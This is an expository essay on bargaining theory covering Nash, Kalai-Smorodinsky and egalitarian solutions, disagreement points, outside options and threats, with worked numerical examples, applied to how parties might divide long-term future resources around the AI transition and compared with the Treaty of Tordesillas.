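# Bargaining power and the disagreement point in dividing the long-term future

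## What is being divided, and the basic terms of bargaining theory

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide what they can gain by reaching an agreement. Each party's share depends in part on what it would get if the talks failed, and theorists call the set of these fallbacks the disagreement point. Most applications concern wages, prices or tariffs, but some philosophers now consider how parties might divide the resources of the long-term future. Rival nations, firms or groups with different values might do this around the AI transition, the period in which AI becomes capable enough to determine who controls most future resources.

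The Treaty of Tordesillas is an old precedent for dividing something that none of the negotiators had seen. On 7 June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, envoys of Portugal and of the Spanish crowns met at Tordesillas, in northwest Spain, and split the lands beyond the Atlantic between them. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's English text, *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the boundary runs from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal took the east and Spain the west, including any lands "to be found and discovered hereafter", and each crown was to keep its part forever. Cartwright's encyclopedia article, *Treaty of Tordesillas*, explains that nobody could locate the line because cartographers had no means of measuring longitude, so a captain at sea could not tell which side he was on. The crowns planned a joint voyage of pilots and astrologers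 to fix its position, but the voyage never took place.

The people who lived on the divided lands sent no envoys because nobody had asked them to. Cartwright notes that their borders played no part in the terms.

The division also did not hold as the two crowns had drawn it. In South America, it gave Portugal only the far east of what is now Brazil. According to Cambridge University Library's *Splitting the world in two* (2019), the Portuguese largely ignored the boundary and pushed much further west, and Spain eventually accepted this expansion. The Netherlands, Britain and France, which had no share in the deal, later built strong navies and attacked both empires.

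### What there is to divide

The most basic candidates for division are energy and matter, since a technologically advanced party could turn them into almost anything it values. They come in star systems and galaxies, which are not interchangeable because groups might value them differently. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several examples. Some groups might want rocky planets at a habitable distance from their star, others might want to preserve beautiful regions of space, and some might care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies. What is available to divide is also uncertain, because an advanced society might still not know whether aliens had already settled a faraway galaxy.

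The parties could also leave the stars undivided and share control of whoever governs them, whether a world government or an AI system that acts for everyone. They would then be dividing influence, in the form of votes or of weights in the system's goals. The value of a 30 per cent share depends on what is being shared. A party that owns 30 per cent of the star systems can do as it likes there, but a party with 30 per cent of the votes under majority rule may get nothing it wants. For example, Forethought points out that a majority could ban goods which it does not especially value but which a minority values highly. A party with 30 per cent of the weight may also get nothing. If an AI system has to maximise 0.3 times the resources that go to one party plus 0.7 times the resources that go to the other, it will give everything to the second party, because each unit counts for more there.

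One reason to negotiate over galaxies before reaching them is that agreements might become much easier to enforce. In an essay from the *Better Futures* series, Forethought suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could make iron-clad contracts possible and so remove the lack of trust that now prevents many deals. AI delegates could also spend abundant time looking for terms that suit everyone. The essay counts early lock-in among the main dangers, because those who hold power at the decisive moment could close off the best futures for every later generation. In the same series, MacAskill (2025) includes space governance among the decisions that will structure the world after advanced AI, and one section is titled "Persistent path-dependence is likely, soon".

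These arguments concern technology that does not exist yet, and the Treaty of Tordesillas is a reason for some caution about them. To try to make the treaty permanent, the envoys of 1494 pledged their rulers' property, swore on the Gospels, and promised not to ask the pope to release them from the oath. It still eroded, because only the strength of the two crowns backed it. An early settlement around the AI transition would last longer only if it were enforced in a new way. Otherwise the parties would reopen the terms whenever power shifted. Enforcement that worked would also preserve the negotiators' mistakes. MacAskill himself thinks that committing today to one vision of the future would be a great mistake.

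### One bargain over 100 units

In a simple bargaining problem, two parties, A and B, can share 100 units of resources in any way they both agree to. If they fail to agree, A gets 20 units, B gets none, and the other 80 are wasted, perhaps in a conflict.

A *party* is any agent or group that takes part in the bargain. It may be a nation, a firm, an individual, an AI system or a value community, meaning people who share a view of what the future should contain, whatever their country. Having a stake in the outcome does not make someone a party. The inhabitants of Brazil had an enormous stake in the Treaty of Tordesillas but took no part in negotiating it.

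The *set of possible agreements* contains every division of up to 100 units between A and B, including wasteful ones such as 30 each. It also contains lotteries, such as a coin toss for the whole amount, which are useful when the prize cannot be divided. The *efficient frontier* is the part of this set where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Here it consists of the divisions that use up all 100 units, such as 50 each or 90 and 10.

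The *disagreement point* is 20 for A and 0 for B. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any single party can bring about disagreement by refusing, while every other outcome needs everyone's consent. A will therefore reject any offer below 20 units, which leaves the part of the frontier from 20 for A and 80 for B to 100 for A and 0 for B. The *surplus* is what agreement adds to the fallbacks, in this case 80 units.

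An even split of the total now differs from an even split of the surplus. If each party takes 50 units, A gains 30 over its fallback and B gains 50. If they halve the surplus, each gains 40, leaving A with 60 units and B with 40. Both deals are efficient and better for each party than disagreement, so the description of the problem doesn't determine which to choose. Choosing requires a *bargaining solution*, a rule that picks one outcome given the possible agreements and the disagreement point. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are the best known.

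Theorists state the problem in utilities rather than units. A party's *utility* for an outcome is a number that represents how much it prefers that outcome, including its attitude to risk. The approach goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which adopted John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's idea of inferring utilities from choices between gambles. To measure B's utility, we set the value of nothing at 0 and the value of all 100 units at 1. We then offer B a choice between 25 units for certain and a gamble that gives 100 units with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. B's utility for 25 units is the value of *p* at which B is indifferent between the two.

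If this probability is one half, then 25 units is B's *certainty equivalent* for a coin toss between everything and nothing. This is the guaranteed amount that B values as much as the gamble. The toss pays 50 units on average, so B is willing to give up 25 units on average to avoid the risk. A risk-neutral party would accept no less than 50 in place of the toss.

Certainty equivalents matter because a fallback may be a gamble. A's 20 units could stand for a one-in-five chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of everything against the others' will. That chance is worth 20 guaranteed units to A if A is risk-neutral, but it could be worth as little as 4 to a party as cautious as B.

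### Units and utilities

The figure of 4 comes from a simple formula. Let A's utility rise in step with its units, and let B's follow the square root of its units, the form that Kıbrıs gives to a risk-averse negotiator in a worked example about tariffs. With each party's utility for all 100 units set at 100, some divisions look like this:

| Units to A | Units to B | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
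| 50 | 50 | 50 | 71 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 63 |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| 96 | 4 | 96 | 20 |

With a quarter of the resources, B already has half of the utility it could get. The two utilities add up to more than 100 in every row, although the units add up to 100. A share of resources is therefore different from a share of utility, and a party that bargains hard for more resources may gain little utility.

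The gap grows when the parties want different things. In one of Forethought's examples, most people hold fairly common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible in the universe. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies. This division of resources is about as unequal as possible, yet each side would get a future close to the best it can imagine. In an example from Nash, Bill owns five objects and Jack owns four. Under Nash's solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill ends up with fewer objects than he started with, but by Nash's figures his utility doubles from 12 to 24.

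The table does not show that B is slightly better off than A at 60 and 40 units, because the two parties' utilities are not on a common scale. Nash's assumptions leave the zero and unit of each utility function arbitrary. If *u* describes a party's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten changes none of A's choices, but A's utility at 60 units becomes 600 against B's 63. Kıbrıs does the same kind of rescaling in the tariff example. When one side's utilities double, its utility under the Nash solution also doubles, but the agreed tariff stays the same.

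Some statements remain true under any such change of scale. A still prefers 60 units to 50, and moving from 20 to 60 units still gives A half of what it would gain by moving from 20 to 100. But a change of scale can make it false that A gains more than B, or that a particular division yields the greatest total utility.

Comparing the parties requires a further assumption. Nash notes that if each party's utility is roughly proportional to money over the relevant range, money can be the common measure, and his solution then gives both the same profit. The table instead scores every party's best outcome as 100. This treats fully satisfying a mild preference as equal to fully satisfying a desperate one, so it is not neutral. Whether it is the right way to treat people is an ethical question that data about their choices between gambles cannot answer.

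### What parties would agree to, and what they ought to agree to

Kıbrıs distinguishes between reading a bargaining solution as a forecast and reading it as a recommendation. On the first, or positive, reading, the rule describes what negotiators will do, and one should judge it by how well it fits real negotiations. On the second, or normative, reading, it is advice an arbitrator might give, and one should judge it by whether it leads to desirable agreements. Nash distinguished the two less sharply. He wanted to determine the satisfaction each party "should expect to get", which sounds like a forecast, but he also called the result a "fair bargain".

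Nash's theory relies on strong idealisations when used to forecast outcomes. It assumes that the parties are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. In the simple case in the 1950 paper, neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This is true of two people swapping a book for a pen but not of states that can attack one another, so any forecast about the AI transition needs a fuller account of what happens when talks fail.

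The normative reading has a different difficulty, which is that the framework treats two negotiations with the same possible utilities and the same disagreement point as the same problem, so they must have the same solution. Kıbrıs calls this property welfarism and notes that it has drawn criticism. If A stole its fallback of 20 units from B in the earlier example, the theft may not matter for a forecast, since B has to reckon with A's fallback however A got it. But the theft could matter more than anything else for a judgement about fairness, and the theory cannot take it into account.

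The Treaty of Tordesillas shows why explaining a division is different from justifying it. In 1493 the pope put the line between Spanish and Portuguese claims 100 leagues west of Cape Verde, and a year later negotiators moved it to 370. One could try to explain the new line by each side's bargaining strengths. As Cartwright puts it, Spain had the potential riches of the Americas and Portugal had the stronger navy. Even if this explanation is complete, it does not show that Portugal had any right to Brazil, or that the two crowns owed nothing to the people who lived there.

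The opposite confusion is also possible. If A's 20 units are stolen, justice might require a division of 10 for A and 90 for B. But A keeps its 20 units if there is no agreement, so B cannot expect A to accept 10 out of self-interest. A would accept only out of a sense of justice or because some power could make it comply.

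## How the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions assign shares

With fallbacks of 20 units for A and nothing for B, a bargaining solution picks one division from a wide range. Theorists usually argue for a solution by the axiomatic method. They list properties, called axioms, that a reasonable rule should have, and prove that only one rule has them all. Anyone who rejects that rule must also reject at least one of the axioms. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, note that no axiom is universally accepted.

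### Nash's axioms and formula

Nash based his solution on four conditions, which later writers usually state like this:

1. Efficiency: the parties do not settle on an agreement if another one would be better for both.
2. Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility does not change the agreement.
3. Symmetry: if swapping the two parties leaves the possible agreements and the disagreement point as they were, both parties get the same utility.
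4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become impossible, but the one the parties would have chosen remains and the disagreement point is the same, they still choose it.

Let uA and uB be the parties' utilities under an agreement, and dA and dB their utilities at the disagreement point. Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all four axioms is to maximise the product

(uA − dA) × (uB − dB)

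over the agreements that leave neither party below its fallback.

Suppose A and B are both risk-neutral, so utility can be measured in units of resources. With fallbacks of 20 and 0, their gains total 80. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the gains, which is largest when they are equal, so A gets 60 units and B gets 40. With fallbacks of 40 and 10, the surplus is 50 and the division is 65 to 35. In general, A gets half of 100 + dA − dB, where dA and dB are the fallbacks of A and B. Adding ten units to both fallbacks leaves the division unchanged, and A gains as much from lowering B's fallback by one unit as from raising its own by one.

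The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also give 60 and 40 in the first example and 65 and 35 in the second. Each party could gain at most the whole surplus, and a unit counts equally for both, so equal gains are also equal fractions of each party's maximum gain.

The three solutions differ when the frontier has another shape. Suppose the efficient agreements satisfy uA/100 + uB/50 = 1, so that A loses two points of utility for each point B gains, and no agreement can give B more than 40. If both fallbacks are zero, Nash's rule maximises uA × (50 − uA/2), which gives 50 to A and 25 to B.

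We can also derive this answer from the axioms, without the formula. If we ignore the cap of 40 and double B's utility scale, the frontier becomes a straight line from 100 for A to 100 for B, so symmetry and efficiency require 50 each. Scale invariance lets us undo the doubling, which gives 50 for A and 25 for B. Restoring the cap removes only agreements that give B more than 40, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the answer stays the same.

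Nash's general proof has the same structure. He rescales the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). Every agreement's utilities then add up to at most 2, because if one had a larger sum, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above the maximum of 1. The set of agreements therefore fits inside a symmetric square whose solution is (1, 1), and by the fourth axiom (1, 1) is also the solution for the set itself.

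### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

If the cap on B's utility falls from 40 to 25, Nash's solution is still 50 and 25, so B gets the most it could get while A gets half of its own maximum. It seems odd that B should concede nothing when its best prospects have become so much worse. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes this as a long-standing criticism of the axiom, which requires the agreement to stay the same even when the loss of options greatly changes the balance of bargaining power.

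Nash defended the axiom by imagining a preliminary promise. If two rational people would consider 50 and 25 a fair bargain when B could get up to 50, they should be willing to promise in advance not to make any deal that gives B more than 25. That promise leaves them with the smaller problem, so its solution should also be 50 and 25. The argument is weakest where it assumes B would promise. If B could get 25 only because it could hold out for more, it would want something in return for giving up that possibility.

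The axiom is easier to defend as advice to an arbitrator. An arbitrator who judges 50 and 25 the fairest of many outcomes has no obvious reason to change that judgement when some of the rejected outcomes are no longer available. This defence assumes that one can judge an outcome's fairness without considering what each party might otherwise have had, which critics of the axiom deny.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's alternative

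Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, also derived a unique solution from four axioms. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced the disputed axiom with individual monotonicity. Rachmilevitch (2010) states this axiom precisely in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*. Suppose the disagreement point and A's best possible outcome stay the same, but the other possibilities change so that, for every utility A might demand, the most B can get is at least as high as before. Then B should not end up worse off.

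Nash's solution can violate this condition. Suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from 0 for A and 100 for B, through 75 for each, to 100 for A and 0 for B. With fallbacks of zero, Nash's solution gives each party 75. A new technology then moves the frontier outwards, to a straight line from 0 for A and 100 for B to 100 for A and 70 for B. Although B could now have more than before at any level of utility for A above zero, the product of their utilities is largest at 100 for A and 70 for B, so Nash's solution gives B 5 points less than before.

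The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on each party's best possible outcome, or *ideal*. This is the most that the party could get from an agreement that leaves the other no worse off than its fallback. If aA and aB are the two ideals, the solution is the efficient agreement at which

(uA − dA) / (aA − dA) = (uB − dB) / (aB − dB).

On a graph, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lies where the frontier meets the straight line from the disagreement point to the point where both parties get their ideal payoffs. In the technology example, both ideals are 100 before and after the change, so each party gets 75 at first and about 76.9 afterwards.

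On the frontier where B's utility cannot exceed 40, the ideals are 100 for A and 40 for B, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B 0.4 points for each point that A gets. Solving 0.4uA = 50 − uA/2 gives 55.6 for A and 22.2 for B, about 56 per cent of each party's ideal. Nash's solution gives 50 and 25. The difference comes entirely from the fourth axiom, because without the cap both solutions would be 50 and 25.

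With the cap at 25, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the parties 66.7 and 16.7, two thirds of each ideal. On a scale where each party's utility runs from zero at its fallback to one at its ideal, the Nash solution is (0.5, 1) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (0.67, 0.67), a distance of about 0.37. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, proves that the two solutions can't be further apart than this in any two-party problem. He thinks the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores B's advantage here and the Nash solution perhaps overemphasises it. He also cites experimental evidence from Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello that people prefer something closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. This is some evidence of what people find acceptable, but much weaker evidence of what a powerful state would sign.

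The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is awkward in its own way, because an outcome nobody expects to reach can affect the terms. When the cap on B's utility rises from 25 to 40, B's utility rises from 16.7 to 22.2 and A's falls from 66.7 to 55.6. The newly possible agreements all give B more than 25, and the parties adopt none of them. A would still have a reason to oppose any widening of B's options.

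### Equal gains and comparable utilities

The egalitarian solution avoids this problem. Under this rule, which Kıbrıs attributes to a 1977 paper by Kalai, the parties take the best agreement at which both gain the same amount:

uA − dA = uB − dB.

With the cap at 40 and fallbacks of zero, the egalitarian solution gives each party 33.3, found by solving u = 50 − u/2. Kalai characterised this solution using strong monotonicity, which means that no party loses when more agreements become possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lacks this property, since A lost when the cap was raised.

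One of the two drawbacks of strong monotonicity is that the egalitarian rule satisfies only a weaker form of efficiency. When B's share is capped at 25, the rule also limits A to 25 to keep the shares equal, although A could have 50 without B losing anything.

The more serious drawback is that the egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. If we double all of B's utilities, the frontier becomes symmetric and the solution is 50 for each party. On B's original scale, that is 50 for A and 25 for B instead of 33.3 each, even though neither party's preferences have changed. The egalitarian solution therefore makes sense only if a point of A's utility and a point of B's represent the same amount of benefit, a comparison that might come from a theory of wellbeing.

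Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, describe a case where equal gains look unfair even on a common scale. They treat groups that must share one statistical model as parties to a bargain. Each group's utility depends on how accurately the model predicts its outcomes, and the disagreement point is a crude baseline prediction. When the model predicts incomes in North Dakota from age, non-white workers have about ten times as much potential improvement over the baseline as white workers. An equal reduction in error would give white workers nearly all of their possible improvement but non-white workers only a small part of theirs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each group 57 per cent of its possible improvement. Whether this is fairer depends on why one group has less to gain. In a bargain over the future, a party with modest ambitions might object that giving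 each side the same fraction of its possible gain rewards the other side for wanting more.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't compare utility between parties, but they need more information than each party's ranking of outcomes. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which both solutions lie halfway between the two parties' favourite outcomes. Squaring one party's costs doesn't change its ranking, but it moves both solutions away from the middle. This is a practical problem because people, or language models acting for them, may be able to rank outcomes but not assign numbers to them. According to Kıbrıs, Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that, for two parties with a continuous range of agreements, the only solutions that depend on rankings alone are dictatorship and permanent disagreement. Gupta and colleagues get around this result by also measuring how far a proposal is from each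 party's favourite outcome, which is not information about utility.

### The effect of a better fallback

Now raise A's fallback from 0 to 20, with B's utility still capped at 40. The solutions are as follows, with A's utility first:

| Solution | Fallbacks 0 and 0 | Fallbacks 20 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 and 25 | 60 and 20 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 55.6 and 22.2 | 60 and 20 |
| Egalitarian | 33.3 and 33.3 | 46.7 and 26.7 |

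Nash's solution maximises (uA − 20) × (50 − uA/2), which peaks at uA = 60. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could gain, which is 80 for A and 40 for B, so B gains half as much as A. Solving (uA − 20)/2 = 50 − uA/2 also gives uA = 60. The egalitarian solution makes the gains equal, so uA − 20 = 50 − uA/2, which gives uA = 46.7, and B gets 26.7.

Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky now agree because the cap no longer matters. It rules out only agreements that would leave A with less than 20, which A would refuse anyway. The remaining agreements form a triangle that becomes symmetric after a change of scale, so efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance are enough to determine the solution. The egalitarian solution still differs because it violates scale invariance.

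A gains under all three rules, and B loses even though its own fallback has not changed. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found more generally that a party never gets less under the best-known solutions, including these three, when its fallback improves and the possible agreements and other fallbacks stay the same.

A party whose fallback improves does not always get a larger share. Rachmilevitch points out that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies a strict version of the condition, while Nash's satisfies only the weak one. On the frontier with a corner at 75 for each party, Nash's solution stays at the corner when A's fallback rises from 0 to 10. This is because moving in either direction reduces the product of the parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 76.3 for A and 71.2 for B. A party that plans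 to spend resources on a better fallback therefore needs to know the shape of the frontier, because the investment may not increase its share.

When there are more than two parties, an improvement in one party's fallback may also benefit another party. Bossert describes a stronger condition from Thomson's work, that only the party whose fallback improves should gain. Nash's solution can violate this condition when two parties want the same thing. Suppose that A, B and C have to choose a policy between 0 and 100. A's and C's utilities equal the policy number, and B's equals 100 minus that number. If all the fallbacks are zero, Nash's solution is a policy of 67. Raising A's fallback to 50 moves it to 79, so C gains 12 points even though its own fallback hasn't changed. Communities with similar values could benefit from each other's power in this way.

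Fallbacks also change when parties make an interim deal that binds them if later talks fail. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) uses the condition that moving the disagreement point towards the solution should not change the solution. In the example with the cap at 40 and fallbacks of zero, suppose the parties first secure half the utilities they would get from a single negotiation, then bargain again. Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule each give the same final agreement as a single negotiation. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the interim deal alters both ideals, so A's utility falls from 55.6 to 52.8 and B's rises from 22.2 to 23.6. B would therefore want to negotiate in stages and A would not.

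### Unequal weights

Nash described his symmetry axiom as expressing equal bargaining skill. If we drop it and keep the other three axioms, we get what Kıbrıs calls the weighted Nash rules. These maximise

(uA − dA)^p × (uB − dB)^(1 − p),

where *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents A's bargaining power. In the simple division of 100 units, A gets its fallback plus a fraction *p* of the surplus. With fallbacks of 20 and 0 and *p* = 3/4, A gets 80 units and B gets 20. At *p* = 1, A gets everything and B is left with its fallback.

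If the aim is to predict an agreement, the weights could stand for negotiating skill or patience. If the aim is to recommend one, they could stand for the number of people each party represents or how much each contributed to the surplus. The axioms don't determine which of these to use. In the simple case, one could describe any efficient division as a weighted Nash solution by choosing *p* to fit it, so the rule constrains the division only when there is an independent reason for the weights.

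Power can now enter the calculation through both the disagreement point and the weights. If A has a fallback of 20 because of its military strength, an analyst who also gives A a weight of 3/4 for that strength counts the same advantage twice. The weights should reflect only differences that the disagreement point does not already capture.

### Alternating offers and patience

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, distinguished two ways of deriving a solution. One starts from axioms, and the other from a model of the negotiation in which each party chooses its moves separately. The best-known such model is Rubinstein's alternating-offers game of 1982. A proposes a division of a prize, and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, B makes the next proposal, and they take turns until one accepts.

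Delay is costly because each party values a unit in the next round at only a fraction of a unit now. Call these fractions, or discount factors, δA and δB. Let *x* be the share that A keeps when A proposes, and *y* the share that B keeps when B proposes. A should offer B exactly what B could get by waiting, so 1 − x = δB × y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δA × x. Together these equations give

x = (1 − δB) / (1 − δA × δB).

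Rubinstein proved that the game has only one equilibrium in which neither party relies on a threat it would not carry out. In this equilibrium, A offers the division above and B accepts immediately.

If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 52.6 per cent because it moves first. At 0.99, A gets 50.3 per cent, so this advantage almost disappears. Kıbrıs reports that Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the agreement converges to Nash's solution as the players become more patient. Parties who pursue their own interests can thus arrive at the division that Nash derived from axioms.

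The more patient party gets a larger share. If A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.98, B loses about twice as much from each round of delay, and A gets 67 per cent. This is close to a weighted Nash solution with *p* = 2/3. If the parties keep their fallbacks of 20 and 0 during the talks and bargain only over the other 80 units, A ends up with about 74 units instead of 60. An outside option, which a party can take only by ending the talks, affects the game differently.

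Around the AI transition, a party's patience might depend on its competitive position as well as its temperament. A developer whose lead is shrinking would lose something with every month of talks, however much it cares about the distant future, while a rival that expects to catch up could wait without that loss. Rubinstein's basic game does not capture this well, because the prize and the discount factors stay the same from round to round and each party knows the other's discount factor. It also predicts immediate agreement, whereas real negotiations often drag on.

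Other games also support Nash's solution. In one he published in 1953, each party names the utility it wants. If the demands are incompatible, the parties usually get their fallbacks but have a small chance of getting what they asked for. As that chance shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches Nash's solution. However, Kıbrıs mentions a game by Hervé Moulin whose equilibrium is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The strategic approach therefore favours Nash's solution only if the actual negotiation resembles the games that lead to it.

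### Neutrality and the disagreement point

Symmetry is the axiom closest to an idea of fairness, but it applies only if the disagreement point is also symmetric. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. They have the same needs and each values every unit equally, but A's fallback is 80 units and B's is nothing. All three solutions give A 90 units and B 10. This doesn't favour A as such, since B would get the 90 units if the fallbacks were reversed. But none of the solutions justifies giving a party 90 units because it could have secured 80 alone.

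The solutions are neutral only between parties whose fallbacks are already settled. Esteban and Sakovics observe that the disagreement point is supposed to be the outcome of some presumably wasteful interaction after talks fail. A's 80 units might be the expected result of a war, a race to build more capable AI, or carrying on as before. Two parties could accept all of Nash's axioms and still disagree about which of these outcomes to use, and therefore about most of the division.

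## What counts as the disagreement point: status quo, outside option or threat

When a union and a factory owner negotiate a new contract, several things could serve as the disagreement point. One is the status quo, which is last year's wage. Another is what each side gets during a strike, when the workers live on strike pay and the owner loses sales. The workers also have an *outside option*, which is the jobs they could take elsewhere if they gave up on the factory. Finally, each side can make a *threat* by committing to worsen the other's fallback if the talks fail. The owner, for example, might promise to close the factory for good, even at a loss.

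The status quo is the easiest of these to observe, but it is a fallback only if it would continue after the talks failed. If last year's contract has expired, the workers cannot get the old wage back by refusing the new one. The same problem arises with distant galaxies. Nobody owns them now, so if the status quo is the disagreement point, every party's fallback is nothing, and two parties who value each unit equally would get half each. But if one party will soon be able to settle the galaxies alone, the galaxies will not stay unclaimed when the talks fail.

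### When an outside option matters

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A could leave the talks and get 30 units elsewhere, while B would get nothing. A common method is to treat the 30 units as A's disagreement payoff and split the remaining 70 equally, which gives A 65 and B 35. If A's outside option were 60, the same method would give A 80 and B 20.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed why this can be a mistake. Suppose A and B are equally patient and take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's game. Without an outside option, they would agree on about 50 units each. A could threaten to leave unless it gets 65, but B has no reason to believe this, because A would get only 30 by leaving instead of 50 by staying. The division therefore stays at about 50 each.

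With an outside option of 60, A would leave rather than accept 50, so B has to offer 60. B does not have to offer more, because A has no better alternative. The division is 60 and 40 instead of 80 and 20. Under what economists call the outside-option principle, an outside option has no effect unless it is better than the deal a party would otherwise get, and then it only sets a minimum for that party's share.

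We can check this with the discount factors from Rubinstein's game. If both are 0.99, A can reject B's offer and expect 50.3 units in the next round, which are worth 49.7 now. B must therefore offer A the larger of 49.7 and A's outside option. An outside option of 30 makes no difference. If it is 60, B offers 60 when it is B's turn. When it is A's turn, A keeps 60.4, because B will accept 39.6 now rather than wait a round for 40.

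Splitting the surplus is correct in a different situation. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky compared a model in which the parties settle because delay is costly with one in which they settle because the talks might collapse. Suppose delay costs nothing, but after each rejected offer there is a probability *q* that the talks end for good, leaving A with 30 units and B with none. Let *x* and *y* again be what A and B keep when they propose, now in units. The equations become:

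100 − x = (1 − q) × y

100 − y = (1 − q) × x + 30q.

Solving these gives x = (130 − 30q) / (2 − q). If the risk of collapse is 1 per cent a round, A gets 65.2 units, and A's share approaches 65 as the risk shrinks towards zero. A's 30 units now affect the division because A may end up with them without choosing to leave.

What a party receives during the talks, which some economists call an inside option, affects the division in the same way. If a court has ordered a factory to stop making noise, the neighbour who won the order can enjoy the quiet while negotiating a payment to lift it. Suppose A receives an income during the talks that would be worth 30 units if it continued forever. Each round of delay then gives A part of those 30 units, and the equations have the same form as before.

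| What A's fallback is | Worth 30 units | Worth 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Income while the talks continue | 65 and 35 | 80 and 20 |
| Payoff if the talks collapse by chance | 65 and 35 | 80 and 20 |
| Payoff A can get only by leaving | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 |

Knowing that A "has 30 units without a deal" is therefore not enough to predict the division. A country that already earns a large income from its AI systems while negotiating is in a stronger position than one that could earn the same income only by leaving the talks.

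The principle also depends on when the parties can leave. In the game above, A can leave after rejecting B's offer. If each party could instead leave as soon as the other rejected its offer, it could make that offer an ultimatum, and even a poor outside option might change the terms.

With three or more parties, some may be able to leave together. Ray and Vohra (2024) extended Nash's solution to this case. They still subtract each party's disagreement payoff from its utility, but they treat what a group could get by itself as a constraint on the agreement. Suppose A, B and C are dividing 100 units and each would get nothing alone, but A and B could leave together and share 80. Equal shares would give A and B only about 67 between them. If we require that they get at least 80 and maximise the product of the three shares, A and B get 40 each and C gets 20. If A and B could get only 60 together,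 equal shares would already satisfy the constraint, so all three would get the same amount.

### How far people use their fallbacks

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the outside-option principle against the common method of splitting the surplus and report that the principle predicted the outcomes better. Their result supports the principle where a party can choose whether to leave, but it does not show how people respond to a fallback they receive whenever they fail to agree.

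Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) ran an experiment to answer the question in their title, *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* Subjects bargained over a sum of money with a series of opponents. In each round, the experimenters randomly drew unequal disagreement payoffs and told both sides these payoffs and the total. Some subjects played a standard version of Nash's demand game, and others bargained without a fixed structure.

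The subjects responded only about half as much as the theory predicts, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. If the same held for a division of 100 units, raising A's fallback from 0 to 30 would increase A's share from 50 to about 57.5, rather than to the predicted 65. The response was weak in both games, from the early rounds to the late ones, and when the stakes changed moderately.

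Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard models in which people maximise expected utility cannot explain this result, even with risk aversion included, whereas a simple model in which people also care about the other side's payoff can. However, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) report that some researchers still think the results of bargaining experiments are essentially in line with game theory, while others think that social preferences explain them better.

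Expecting the same restraint from states or AI developers would be risky. The subjects got their fallbacks at random, so they could easily have had their opponent's. A government that has spent decades building its military strength may feel more entitled to use it, and its negotiators answer to people at home who want a good deal.

### Threats as part of the bargain

In his 1953 paper, Nash considers the case where the parties can choose their fallbacks. In the first stage of his variable-threat game, each party commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. In the second stage they bargain, with the outcome those actions would produce as the disagreement point.

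With risk-neutral parties, A's share is half of 100 + dA − dB, so A should choose the threat that makes dA − dB as large as possible, even if this lowers its own fallback. Suppose failure would normally leave each party with 20 units, but A can commit to use 10 of its units on an action that deprives B of 20. The disagreement point moves from (20, 20) to (10, 0), and the agreed division from (50, 50) to (55, 45). A gains 5 units without carrying out the threat, because both sides prefer the agreement to failure.

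The threat works because it hurts B more than it hurts A. If A had to lose 20 units to make B lose 20, the division would stay equal. If A would lose more than B, making the threat would reduce A's share.

B may be able to make the same threat. Each cell of this table gives the disagreement point and then the resulting division, with A's units first. A fallback of −10 means the party also loses 10 units it already owned.

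| | B makes no threat | B makes the threat |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | (20, 20): 50 and 50 | (0, 10): 45 and 55 |
| A makes the threat | (10, 0): 55 and 45 | (−10, −10): 50 and 50 |

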